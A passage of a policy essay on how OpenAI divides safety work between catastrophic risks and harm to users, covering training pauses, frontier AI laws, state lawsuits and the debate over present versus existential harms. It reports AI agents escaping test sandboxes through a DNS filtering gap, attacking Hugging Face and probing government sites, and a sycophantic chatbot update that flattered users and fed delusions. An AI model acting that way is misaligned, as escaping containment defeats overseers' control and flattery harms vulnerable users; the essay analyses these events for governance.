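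The July case comes from OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). The company used the failures to build new tests.

*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the August pause was the first time OpenAI had paused part of its AI development over safety concerns. OpenAI said the new security measures had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Experts had told Fortune that the computing power used to investigate the break-in probably cost $4 million to $15 million, not counting engineers' time or the delayed research. The pause took time from work on future products, but work on customer-facing products continued, so people using ChatGPT that month would have had little reason to notice it.

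In September an OpenAI agent was practising web searches on a stored copy of the internet. It found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that looks up web addresses, and used it to reach a public chatbot. *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (IANS, 2026) quotes a report in which the company admits that its safety case had assumed the model couldn't reach the live internet. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused the rest. Before resuming on 1 October, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of their sandboxes and fixed the flaws they found. The company says it expects to "hit pause" again, according to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026).

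The delay to GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence that safety staff can delay a nearly finished product. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against the risk of unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI announced the delay a day before Altman's keynote at its annual developer conference, when a company would normally like to have a new model to show (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

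It also came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, while lawmakers were pressing companies to slow down, so OpenAI may have gained some goodwill from the delay. The delay was still real, but the timing makes it harder to predict what the company would do under less political pressure.

OpenAI has also given some staff a more routine power to stop work, and the researchers who wanted a break reminder had nothing comparable. If OpenAI's monitoring system reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary and the teams on call can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity and don't have to persuade a product manager first.

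Anthropic said it didn't need such a pause because its safeguards prevent the behaviour that led OpenAI to pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that both companies were slowing or staging some releases but "neither is stopping".

### Executives' attention

Executives can attend to only a few problems at a time, so the tracks may well compete for their attention with each other and with the product. At OpenAI, executives have mostly attended to problems that surprised them. In March 2025, the month the M.I.T. study came out, Altman received emails from users about their revelations. He forwarded the emails to a few senior colleagues and asked them to look into it. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, said this put the new behaviour "on our radar".

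By August OpenAI had a new default model, GPT-5, that flattered users less and pushed back against delusions. Some users found it cold and felt they had lost a friend. In mid-October Altman said OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and that ChatGPT could be friendlier again. The company let people choose ChatGPT's personality and planned to allow erotic conversations for adults.

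The same month, Turley declared a "Code Orange" to all employees. Four people with access to the company's Slack told the Times that he described "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and said the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users. He linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year.

Everyone at OpenAI now knew that the company had a growth target for December, and there was no equally prominent number for distressed users. Employees deciding how warm or clingy the chatbot should be would know that their managers were more likely to ask about growth. The target wasn't an instruction to make the chatbot less safe, and OpenAI also released an update that month that improved its replies to people in distress. The company calls its aim "healthy engagement" and says that people return because ChatGPT is useful.

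In 2026 the surprises came from agents. Siddiqui recounts that after the Hugging Face break-in, warnings from former researchers and several resignations, Altman discussed a voluntary pause with rival companies at a staff meeting in September. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) describes the company as shifting resources towards safety. Those resources went to containing and monitoring its most capable models. A few weeks later, ChatGPT's alerts to parents were reported to have failed. The shift and the failure may be unrelated, but if product safety ever suffers from a lack of executives' attention, it will probably be at times like this.

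### Did work on catastrophes crowd out product safety?

OpenAI's explanation of the GPT-4o update gives some support to the view that work on catastrophic risks such as bioweapons can take attention away from problems such as sycophancy. The company had "extensive evaluation and testing in place before launch" for catastrophic risks, but for sycophancy it had only a few testers who felt uneasy about the update.

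I don't find a trade of this kind in the evidence, however, and the missing test would have been cheap.

Anthropic, which worried about catastrophes at least as much as OpenAI did, had built a sycophancy test three years earlier. OpenAI already had staff working on sycophancy tests and on emotional reliance. Nobody in either account of the HH decision argues for rushing it so that testers could return to testing for bioweapons capabilities. OpenAI was weighing the doubts of people who had talked to the model against figures showing that users liked it.

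Dangerous-capability testing and alignment research were also losing arguments over resources at about the same time. Leike's team couldn't get the computing power it wanted, and the reported cut in testing time came in the same month as HH. If catastrophe work had been taking resources from product safety, it should have looked better supplied. Growth and the race to release the next model explain both sets of failures more simply.

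Work on catastrophes may still have influenced what OpenAI's staff recognised as a safety problem. The tests that could block a release were mostly about malicious users, whether they wanted a scam or a pathogen. A chatbot that harms a well-meaning person by agreeing with him is a different kind of problem, and some testers attributed the trouble with HH to tone and style. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* says the company deals with each risk according to its impact and "how much we can affect it today". Sycophancy should have ranked high on the company's ability to affect it, since OpenAI removed much of it within days once users complained.

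It is more plausible that one track took resources directly from the other in the second half of 2026, when OpenAI was rebuilding its research systems, investigating its agents and monitoring far more of their work. Even then, the documented disruption was to frontier research and the release of GPT-6.1. All the pauses were over what models might do by themselves or to computer systems. In May 2025, OpenAI also promised to hold back a model over how it treats people who confide in it, but no comparable public case has tested that promise.

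## What laws and lawsuits demand of each track

A company can usually rewrite a voluntary safety policy that becomes inconvenient, but it has much less freedom with a statute or a court order. To address extreme dangers, lawmakers in the United States and Europe mostly require companies to publish their plans, test their models and report what goes wrong. To address harm to users, they rely more on lawsuits after the injury, although they have begun to add some requirements.

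### Duties before a catastrophe

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025), quotes the governor's office calling it the first frontier AI safety law in the country. The law applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, and most heavily to those with over $500 million in annual revenue. These large developers must publish a frontier safety framework and follow it. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. The law also protects employees who raise concerns.

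SB 53 defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. This threshold is far below the thousands of deaths in OpenAI's framework. But the single-incident requirement excludes thousands of separate injuries to chatbot users, which OpenAI's definition arguably includes.

New York, Illinois and the EU have similar rules:

| Rules | Who must comply | Main duties | Start | Maximum penalty |
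|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Mainly frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue | Framework, model reports, incident reports within 15 days | January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Mainly the same companies | Much the same, but incident reports within 72 hours | January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois SB 315 | Mainly the same companies | Much the same, plus yearly independent audits | January 2027, audits from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
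| EU code of practice, safety chapter | Companies that sign it, for their most capable models | Framework, risk report to the EU's AI Office before release, outside evaluation, incident reports within 2 to 15 days | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 | Under the AI Act, 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

New York requires the same frameworks and model reports as California and uses the same definition of catastrophic risk, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A company that complies in California therefore has little new testing to do. New York also adds a supervisor, which the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes as a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services with the power to write further rules. Large developers must register with the department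 and share the cost of administering the registrations, as Cybersecurity Law Report explains in *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*.

Unlike California and New York, Illinois requires audits (Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* covers the law in detail). The auditors must have the right expertise and no financial conflicts of interest, and the state may publish a list of companies that comply, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). The audits don't begin until 2028 (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026), so nobody knows yet how demanding they will be.

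The EU code is voluntary, but signing it is the simplest way for a company to show that it complies with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. Meta refused but must still comply with the Act. The code requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; hacking; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. OpenAI therefore has to assess manipulation for the EU even though it removed persuasion from its own framework.

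The maximum fines also differ: a company with $50 billion in annual sales could owe the EU $1.5 billion, while California's limit is $1 million per violation. California's bill originally allowed $10 million, but legislators reduced it, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. They also dropped a requirement that companies publish their risk assessments for models used only internally. Companies instead send summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which keeps them confidential.

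### Rules about harm to users

California's SB 243, which also took effect in January 2026, covers companion chatbots, which can meet a user's social needs through humanlike conversation. Companies must have a procedure for responding to suicidal users, publish it, and refer those users to crisis services. From July 2027, they must also report each year how many crisis referrals they made. At least every three hours, they must remind users they know are minors that they are talking to a machine and should take a break. OpenAI's researchers had struggled to get a similar reminder into ChatGPT.

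Anyone injured by a violation of SB 243 can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. SB 53 gives injured people no such right, and only the attorney general can seek its penalties.

The EU's ban on "nudification" apps, which use AI to make sexual images of real people without their consent, began to apply on 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, December 2026). The ban also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The AI Act's highest fines, for prohibited practices, are €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. They exceed the fines for breaking the rules on catastrophic risk, perhaps because a ban is easier to define than an adequate safety test.

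American officials can often act against a harmful product without a new law. In January 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, ordered xAI to stop the creation and distribution of sexual images made with its chatbot, Grok. *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) cites existing criminal and civil law. The states suing OpenAI rely heavily on consumer protection statutes, which broadly prohibit unfair or deceptive business practices. A company can violate such a statute by falsely claiming that its chatbot is safe for teenagers.

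### The Raine case

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Altman in San Francisco in August 2025, four months after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide. They allege that ChatGPT gave him information about suicide methods and discouraged him from confiding in his family. They also allege that OpenAI shortened GPT-4o's safety testing to a week to launch it before a Google product. According to their complaint, OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, but nobody intervened.

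OpenAI denies that it caused his death. It answered that he had thought about suicide long before he used ChatGPT, that the chatbot urged him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he violated the company's terms of use by getting around the chatbot's safeguards.

Both sides may be right about much of this. A chatbot can recommend a helpline a hundred times and still give a terrible answer later, as OpenAI has admitted can happen in long conversations. A court would have a harder time deciding whether he would have lived if ChatGPT had behaved differently.

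The case quickly got people inside OpenAI to act. In September 2025, Bonta said he was "encouraged" after talking to Altman about the case and other harm to children. Insurance Journal's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI's Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025) quotes him as saying that OpenAI had put "some of their top people in a room with us", and he thought the company was making changes urgently. His account is unusually direct evidence that a lawsuit redirected senior staff, though OpenAI was also facing bad publicity, and executives had known about some distressed users since March.

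Many more families have sued since. California's courts have brought many of the cases into one coordinated proceeding (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). Around the end of November, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* (2026) reported that the families were still learning whether the law could hold the company responsible.

### The states against OpenAI

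| Plaintiff | Filed in 2026 | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Florida | 1 June | Up to $10,000 per violation, damages, repayment of profits and court-ordered changes |
| Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia | 14 October | Financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards |
| Texas | 23 October | $10,000 per violation, independent safety reviews and a ban on ChatGPT for minors |
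| California | 16 November | $2,500 per violation, repayment and court-ordered changes |

No court appears to have decided the merits of any of these suits by early December, so the claims remain allegations.

Florida's complaint against OpenAI and Sam Altman has ten counts, including negligence, fraud and public nuisance (PPC Land, 2026, *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*). The Florida Attorney General's Office blames an "insatiable quest to win the AI arms race" and wants Altman held personally liable. A federal judge returned the case to state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). Florida then asked for a temporary injunction to keep minors off ChatGPT and stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails (Stan, 2026, *Stop calling it safe*). If a judge granted the request on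 new models, a suit largely about harm to users would interrupt frontier research.

The eight states that sued OpenAI in October share lawyers and large parts of their complaints. They allege that ChatGPT encourages delusions, gives dangerous medical advice and helps people plan violence, and that OpenAI misled parents about its safety. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) compares the suits with Meta's $18 billion settlement over children's safety, which gives OpenAI some idea of the possible cost. But only eight attorneys general joined these suits, while 42 took part in the 2023 litigation against Meta (Newsroom America, *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026).

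OpenAI told reporters that it had "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system could be perfect. It had introduced ChatGPT for Teens in August, between Florida's suit and these eight. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports a more basic defence in the Florida State University shooting cases, which private plaintiffs brought. OpenAI argues there that ChatGPT isn't a product, and that a chatbot isn't liable when a criminal uses factual information. If courts accepted that ChatGPT isn't a product, plaintiffs could no longer claim strict product liability, under which a maker is liable for a defect even if it was careful. They could still allege negligence or deception.

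The complaints also use OpenAI's statements about future dangers. Bernard and Hendrix report that the states cite its allegedly unfulfilled pledge of computing power for safety research as part of a "façade of safety". It is uncertain whether OpenAI broke the pledge. But if a vague promise to alignment researchers can become evidence in a consumer case, a company's lawyers have good reason to make the next promise vaguer or prevent it, though it would be better to make a specific promise and keep it.

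Politics may have influenced some of these decisions. Seven of the eight attorneys general are Republicans, and *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI* (Klibanoff, 2026) points out that Elon Musk, a competitor of OpenAI, was funding the Senate campaign of Paxton, the Texas attorney general. WBAP's *Paxton Sues OpenAI And Sam Altman Over Suicide Claims* (2026) describes the allegations, which have to be judged on the evidence, regardless of who benefits.

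### California's suit over a failed test

California's investigation is different because it concerns what OpenAI did while testing its models. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a coalition of attorneys general demanded answers from the company. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office said in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* that OpenAI had "released" the model responsible, but it had not, so rules that apply when a company releases a model would not have covered the break-in. California opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Attorney General's Office in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

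California alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment, ignored signs that agents had already escaped, and misled the public about its safeguards. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) also reports an allegation that OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, then refused to give details. The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, an old doctrine about conduct that endangers or interferes with the community. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) adds that Bonta wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices he considers risky.

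OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has found. It pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published, the organisations it had notified and the safeguards it had strengthened. These steps show a serious response after July, but they don't rebut the claim that the attack was foreseeable in June.

The fines could be trivial or huge, depending on how a judge counts violations. OpenAI would owe $200,000 per defendant if the judge counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, but $2.5 billion if the judge counted each of a million Californians misled by its promises. An order about how OpenAI may test its models would probably matter more than the smaller fine and might matter more than the larger one.

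Such an order could do harm if a judge wrote it badly. The complaint objects that OpenAI "deliberately omits or removes" safeguards during experiments. A company forbidden to do this would learn less about its most dangerous models. An order to contain the tests properly would avoid that problem.

### Damage that no company could pay for

Lawsuits work well for product harm because it usually has an identifiable victim, and the company will still exist to pay. A catastrophe could cause more damage than any company could pay for. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, after a 1986 article by Steven Shavell.

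Suppose a company could pay at most $500 billion before going bankrupt, and a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion. A $2 billion precaution that reduced the chance of the catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points would prevent $10 billion in expected damage, so the public should want it. But it would save the company only $500 million in expected payouts, so liability alone would not make it worth buying. If the worst possible outcome were instead $5 billion in injuries to users, the company could pay in full, and the threat of lawsuits could make it consider the whole cost.

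The company's owners would still lose everything in a catastrophe, and its staff might be among the dead, so they have reasons to be careful even without the threat of a lawsuit. But those reasons are also limited by what they personally can lose. This limit is the main argument for requiring companies to test models and show their safeguards before release.

Liability for product harm also has gaps. Many people who deteriorate while using a chatbot never connect the two, and those who do have to prove the connection. Lawsuits can also discourage a company from looking for harm. The 377 flagged messages that help the Raines exist because OpenAI had a classifier to flag them, and a company without one would have left less evidence. SB 243 partly corrects this by requiring companies to count referrals.

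California's Hugging Face suit shows that a state can also ask courts to act on extreme dangers before a disaster. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, made a related proposal in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He wants courts to add punitive damages when an AI system causes a modest injury in a way that could easily have been catastrophic, to cover the risk of harm too large for the company to have paid for. California is asking for penalties and an injunction instead of punitive damages, but its reasoning is similar. The California Attorney General's Office argues in *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) that the public shouldn't have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's "unsafe experiments".

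Duties before release are still needed, because the suit depends on outsiders having noticed a near miss and on the break-in having been small enough that everyone could still go to court. There might be no such warning before a model gave a terrorist a working pathogen.

### Do reporting duties pay for safety work?

None of the three state laws sets a minimum number of safety staff, a share of computing power or a score that would stop a release. They mostly require a company to follow its own framework, which it can change. SB 53 requires the company to publish and justify such changes but doesn't forbid them. Anthropic, for example, removed its general promise to pause in February 2026, after the law took effect.

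The EU code more directly calls on signatories to give the people responsible for the most serious risks enough staff, money, information and computing power. What counts as enough is still a matter of judgment, but an official could at least ask for the numbers. Such a rule would make it easier to check a promise like the one OpenAI made to its Superalignment team.

Companies haven't published what they spent on safety before and after these laws, so outsiders can't measure the effect on spending. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, it said the bill would formalise practices that it and other leading developers already followed. This suggests the law added little work for them, though it could still keep them from dropping existing practices such as publishing safety reports. OpenAI and Google had released such reports late or not at all in spring 2025.

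Incident reporting might have more effect, because a company has to monitor its models to have anything to report. But the definition of a reportable incident is narrow. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* sets out New York's version, which closely follows California's. A loss of control counts if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring counts only if it happens outside a test "designed to elicit this behavior" and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

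The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody and happened during a test, though the test was designed to measure hacking rather than deception. OpenAI could plausibly have argued that SB 53 didn't require it to report the incident, but California also had plausible grounds to disagree. The EU code fits the incident better because it covers serious cybersecurity breaches even when nobody is injured, although the main model responsible wasn't on sale.

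It is hard to establish whether OpenAI filed a report under SB 53, because incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, according to the bill's legislative digest on CalMatters. Confidentiality can make companies more candid and keeps details from attackers, but it also prevents outsiders from seeing whether a report led to any action. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary that omits companies' names but should at least show how many incidents they considered serious enough to report.

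## The case for putting present harms first

The laws on frontier AI mostly let companies decide how to divide their safety staff. Many critics want companies to start with the people AI is already hurting. *Nature* argued this in a June 2023 editorial, "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, a paper on how the public debate handles risk, quotes the editorial's conclusion that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". Alex Hanna and Emily Bender argued similarly that year in *Scientific American*, pointing to wrongful arrests, surveillance, defamation and deepfake pornography.

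These writers were mostly addressing governments and the public. Some of their arguments apply better than others to the narrower question of how a company should divide its safety staff.

### People who are already hurt

A company has a particular duty to people its product injures. It chose to release the product, it earns money from it, and nobody else can change how the model replies. The Raines can point to specific messages and ask why nobody intervened. The victims of a future biological attack would matter just as much, but someone else would have to decide to attack them. This argument from responsibility is strongest when a company knows about an injury and has a cheap way to prevent the next one. It is a much weaker reason for a company that has already made the cheap fixes to hire another hundred reviewers.

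It also covers more people than product safety teams usually study. A man arrested because of a mistaken facial recognition match, or a woman whose face appears in a deepfake, may never have used the product that harmed them.

### Finding out whether a fix works

Product safety staff can often test a fix on real users. For example, OpenAI's researchers proposed a break reminder, and the company could have shown it to one random group of users and not to another, then compared how many people in each showed signs of distress.

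Trials of safeguards against rare problems need very large groups. OpenAI estimates that 0.15 percent of users show explicit signs of suicidal planning in a given week. If a new safeguard cut this by a tenth, OpenAI would need about a million people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the improvement at the usual level of statistical significance, even if it counted every case correctly. With a classifier that caught 90 percent of real cases and wrongly flagged 1 percent of everyone else, it would need about 10 million in each. ChatGPT has more than 900 million weekly users, so even the larger trial would involve only about 2 percent of them. By comparison, the trial of novices doing laboratory work had 153 participants.

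OpenAI already knows how to run such comparisons. It used one to choose the GPT-4o version called HH. That comparison measured return visits, and with enough users it could also have measured signs of delusion.

However, a problem isn't large just because a company can count it. A company that paid only for what it could count would spend nothing on a rare disaster until it happened. Some dangerous-capability evaluations, such as hacking tests, also give very clear results. The argument therefore favours product safety mainly over the tests that are hardest to interpret, such as those for biological weapons. It supports more product safety work as long as the next fix produces a benefit the company can demonstrate. It also supports better product safety work, because OpenAI has had the users and methods to publish how often its models fail but has mostly published percentage improvements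 instead.

### What only the company can see

Outsiders can do much of the work on extreme dangers. METR and the UK AI Security Institute test models for dangerous abilities, and governments know things about nuclear weapons that companies can't legally study. But nobody outside OpenAI can count how many ChatGPT users show signs of psychosis in a given week, and if a company doesn't check its own conversations for signs of harm, probably nobody will. Outsiders have to guess from surveys, lawsuits and news stories, and Strauss and colleagues found that the companies had published very little that would help.

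A company also has sole control of a model before release, including the versions without safeguards that testers need. But lending a model to an outside tester for a few weeks is much easier than handing over millions of private conversations. So the argument does support more product safety work inside companies, at least while only they can study the data. They could instead let approved researchers run analyses on company servers and take away only the totals, as some national statistics offices do with tax records. Outsiders could then do some of this work and check the companies' own figures.

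### Damage without a single disaster

In *Two types of AI existential risk* (2025), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh argues that small harms from AI could add up to a catastrophe. She distinguishes this accumulative risk from decisive risk, in which a single overwhelming event, such as a superintelligent system taking control, causes the catastrophe. In the accumulative case, harms including manipulation, surveillance, insecurity and economic disruption reinforce one another and weaken institutions over years, until a shock that society would once have survived causes a collapse.

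*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) had already made the related argument that short-term harms from AI can make other existential risks worse. Suppose a severe pandemic has a 20 percent chance of starting in the next decade, and governments would have a 10 percent chance of failing to contain it. The chance of an uncontained pandemic is then 2 percent. If false medical advice and a loss of trust raised the chance of failure to 15 percent, the chance of an uncontained pandemic would rise to 3 percent, even if no AI had helped anyone make a pathogen.

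Those numbers are invented, and nobody has good real ones. The 2022 paper describes itself as a first step and calls for other researchers to estimate the likelihoods. The mechanism is plausible but hard to compare with a dangerous capability that testers have seen a model use.

Even so, Kasirzadeh's argument seriously challenges how companies decide what belongs in their frameworks. OpenAI's framework leaves out gradual harm that there is still time to correct. But if every step looks correctable, the company may not notice when it becomes too late to correct the harm. To guard against this, it would have to watch for slow trends across society as well as for users in crisis.

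A decline in trust or a rise in loneliness would have many causes besides chatbots, and no company could tell from its own data how much its products contributed. The argument that harms accumulate is therefore a better reason to do more research on long-term social effects than to hire more people to read flagged conversations. Neither product safety teams nor the teams that test for dangerous capabilities do much of this research now.

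### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think a sudden catastrophe is much less likely than many AI companies suppose. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades. Developers can produce a new model in months, but hospitals and banks need years to learn to use it safely. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to stay in control through ordinary means such as audits, monitoring and limits on what a system can access. If they are right, inequality, lost trust and damage to democracy deserve far more attention than a machine takeover.

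They also think most defences against misuse belong outside the model. An email filter can stop a phishing message regardless of who or what wrote it. Product safety staff therefore have a reason to spend less time on some kinds of fraud, since banks and email providers can catch much of it. But the argument doesn't apply to a user in distress, because usually no third party checks the chatbot's reply before the user reads it.

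The events of 2026 have weakened part of their case, because slow adoption protects people only from harm that depends on adoption. Roughly 700 of OpenAI's experimental agents attacked Hugging Face, which had not adopted them. Astra's attack on a hardened browser also didn't require any bank or hospital to change how it worked.

Other events fit Narayanan and Kapoor's view quite well. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model responsible for the break-in, and monitoring is one of the ordinary controls Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave defenders time to repair their software, which is close to the resilience they favour. The novices in the laboratory trial gained little from AI, although the models they used are now old. A reader could reasonably accept Narayanan and Kapoor's view of elections and the economy but reject it for hacking, where companies now have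 good reason to test for extreme dangers whatever they think of the rest of the argument.

### Does talk of catastrophe distract people?

*Nature*'s editorial and the article by Hanna and Bender also suggest that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from present harm. Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo raised a version of this concern in *Nature* in 2016, before ChatGPT existed. Part of this concern is a claim about cause and effect that researchers can test.

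*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 participants. Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned participants to a control group that saw no headlines or to groups that read five news headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity, its immediate harms or its benefits. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real news items in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing wouldn't affect the answers. Participants then rated AI's ability to cause each kind of outcome, how likely the outcomes were, or how large their impact would be. Hoes and Gilardi registered their hypotheses in advance.

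If catastrophe distracts people, those who read about threats to humanity should have rated immediate harms lower than the control group did. Mostly they didn't:

| Experiment in 2024 | Participants | What they rated about immediate harms | Effect of catastrophe headlines | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| February | 3,000 in the US | AI's capability (1–5) | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| May | 1,500 in the US, 1,500 in the UK | Likelihood (1–10) | +0.36 | 0.37 |
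| May | Same | Impact (1–10) | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| June | 4,800 in the US | AI's capability (1–5) | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| June | Same | AI's capability (1–10) | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| June | Same | Likelihood (1–10) | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| June | Same | Impact (1–10) | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The adjusted P-value allows for the large number of hypotheses, and researchers usually look for a value below 0.05. Only one of the seven results suggests distraction. Its adjusted P-value was just above 0.05, and the effect did not appear in the larger June experiment. The headlines did raise people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. In June, participants still rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

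This is good evidence against a simple form of the claim, that reading about extinction makes someone care less about bias or job losses. It is weaker evidence about the effects of years of news coverage, since people read only five headlines and answered straight away.

The blog post *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* goes too far in concluding from the study that the distraction claim "simply is not true". In a University of Zurich news release, Hoes says only that discussing long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present problems.

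Participants in the experiments could rate both kinds of risk ten out of ten, but a company manager with one vacancy has to choose between a psychiatrist and a virologist. Public concern may influence that choice, but the experiments didn't measure whether it does. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) says the experiments don't establish what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and expertise. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make well-documented harms less visible.

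The little evidence about institutions is mixed. California's laws on catastrophic risk and companion chatbots took effect in the same month, so its legislators evidently dealt with both. At OpenAI, growth explains the neglect of sycophancy better than work on catastrophic risk does. Figures on how each company divided hiring and computing power between the two kinds of safety work, before and after a scare about extreme risks, would show much more than another survey.

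Work on present harms may also win public support more easily. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and report that concern about AI rises when the messages are about jobs, relationships or mental health. They wanted to learn how to mobilise the public, and argue that warnings of extinction have not kept people mobilised for long. If they are right, companies will face more outside pressure over distressed users than over the risk of AI helping someone make a pathogen, even if warnings of catastrophe continue.

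### Trusting a company with something larger

If a company mishandles a harm it knows about, outsiders have less reason to trust it with a more dangerous one. Adler argued in his October 2025 essay that OpenAI and its rivals should show they can manage today's risks if they want people to trust them to build far more powerful systems.

Outsiders can learn more from this about a company's priorities than about its skill. Recognising mania in a conversation takes different expertise from securing a sandbox, but in both cases the same leaders decide whether staff doubts justify delaying a launch. OpenAI released HH despite its testers' doubts, which is a bad sign for any case in which the evidence of danger is a few experts' unease. But OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. Its leaders may have learned from earlier mistakes, or they may take agents that break rules more seriously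 than chatbots that flatter people.

Outsiders also have a chance to check whether a company keeps its promises about present harms. Parents, for example, can notice when a promised alert never comes. They would find it much harder to tell whether a weapons filter works, and nobody should wait for an attack to find out.

The trust argument mostly supports better decisions in both kinds of safety work, such as formally considering testers' doubts in launch reviews. It supports hiring more product safety staff only where understaffing caused the failure, as may be true of the small OpenAI team that was falling behind on disturbing conversations.

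### Learning from today's failures

OpenAI thinks that handling today's problems will prepare it for later ones. In its statement on safety and alignment, OpenAI explains that it used to expect artificial general intelligence to arrive as a sudden jump. A company that expects a jump has little to practise on, so it treats weak systems with exaggerated caution, as OpenAI did when it at first withheld GPT-2. OpenAI now expects a series of gradually more useful systems. On that view, it can learn how to make the next system safe by releasing the current one and seeing what goes wrong, an approach it calls iterative deployment.

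If the argument is correct, safety work on today's chatbots also prepares companies for more dangerous models. There is some evidence for this. OpenAI learned from GPT-3 that it had worried about the wrong kinds of misuse. At Anthropic, methods for linking spammers' accounts also help expose state-sponsored hackers.

But lessons carry over only if the stronger model fails in roughly the same ways as the weaker one, the company notices the failure and fixes the cause before the next release, and the damage is small enough to recover from. OpenAI accepts some of these limits. It says that what it learns from earlier models is "useful but not definitive" for later ones, and that some future risks may be unacceptable whatever the benefits. In such cases it might release a model only to trusted users, as it later did with Astra's most advanced hacking abilities.

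### David Robinson's objection

David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, thinks the company has already outgrown this method. He announced his resignation in *The Atlantic* on 3 October 2026, after three and a half years at the company. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) says he wrote the safety reports for 12 launches and thinks AI companies aren't being "nearly careful enough". 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏* (2026), a sensational Chinese article that relays much of his essay, says he also led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework.

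Robinson accepts that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error", but he objects that this method guarantees occasional failures. According to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026), he thinks the stakes of those failures grow as the technology becomes more capable.

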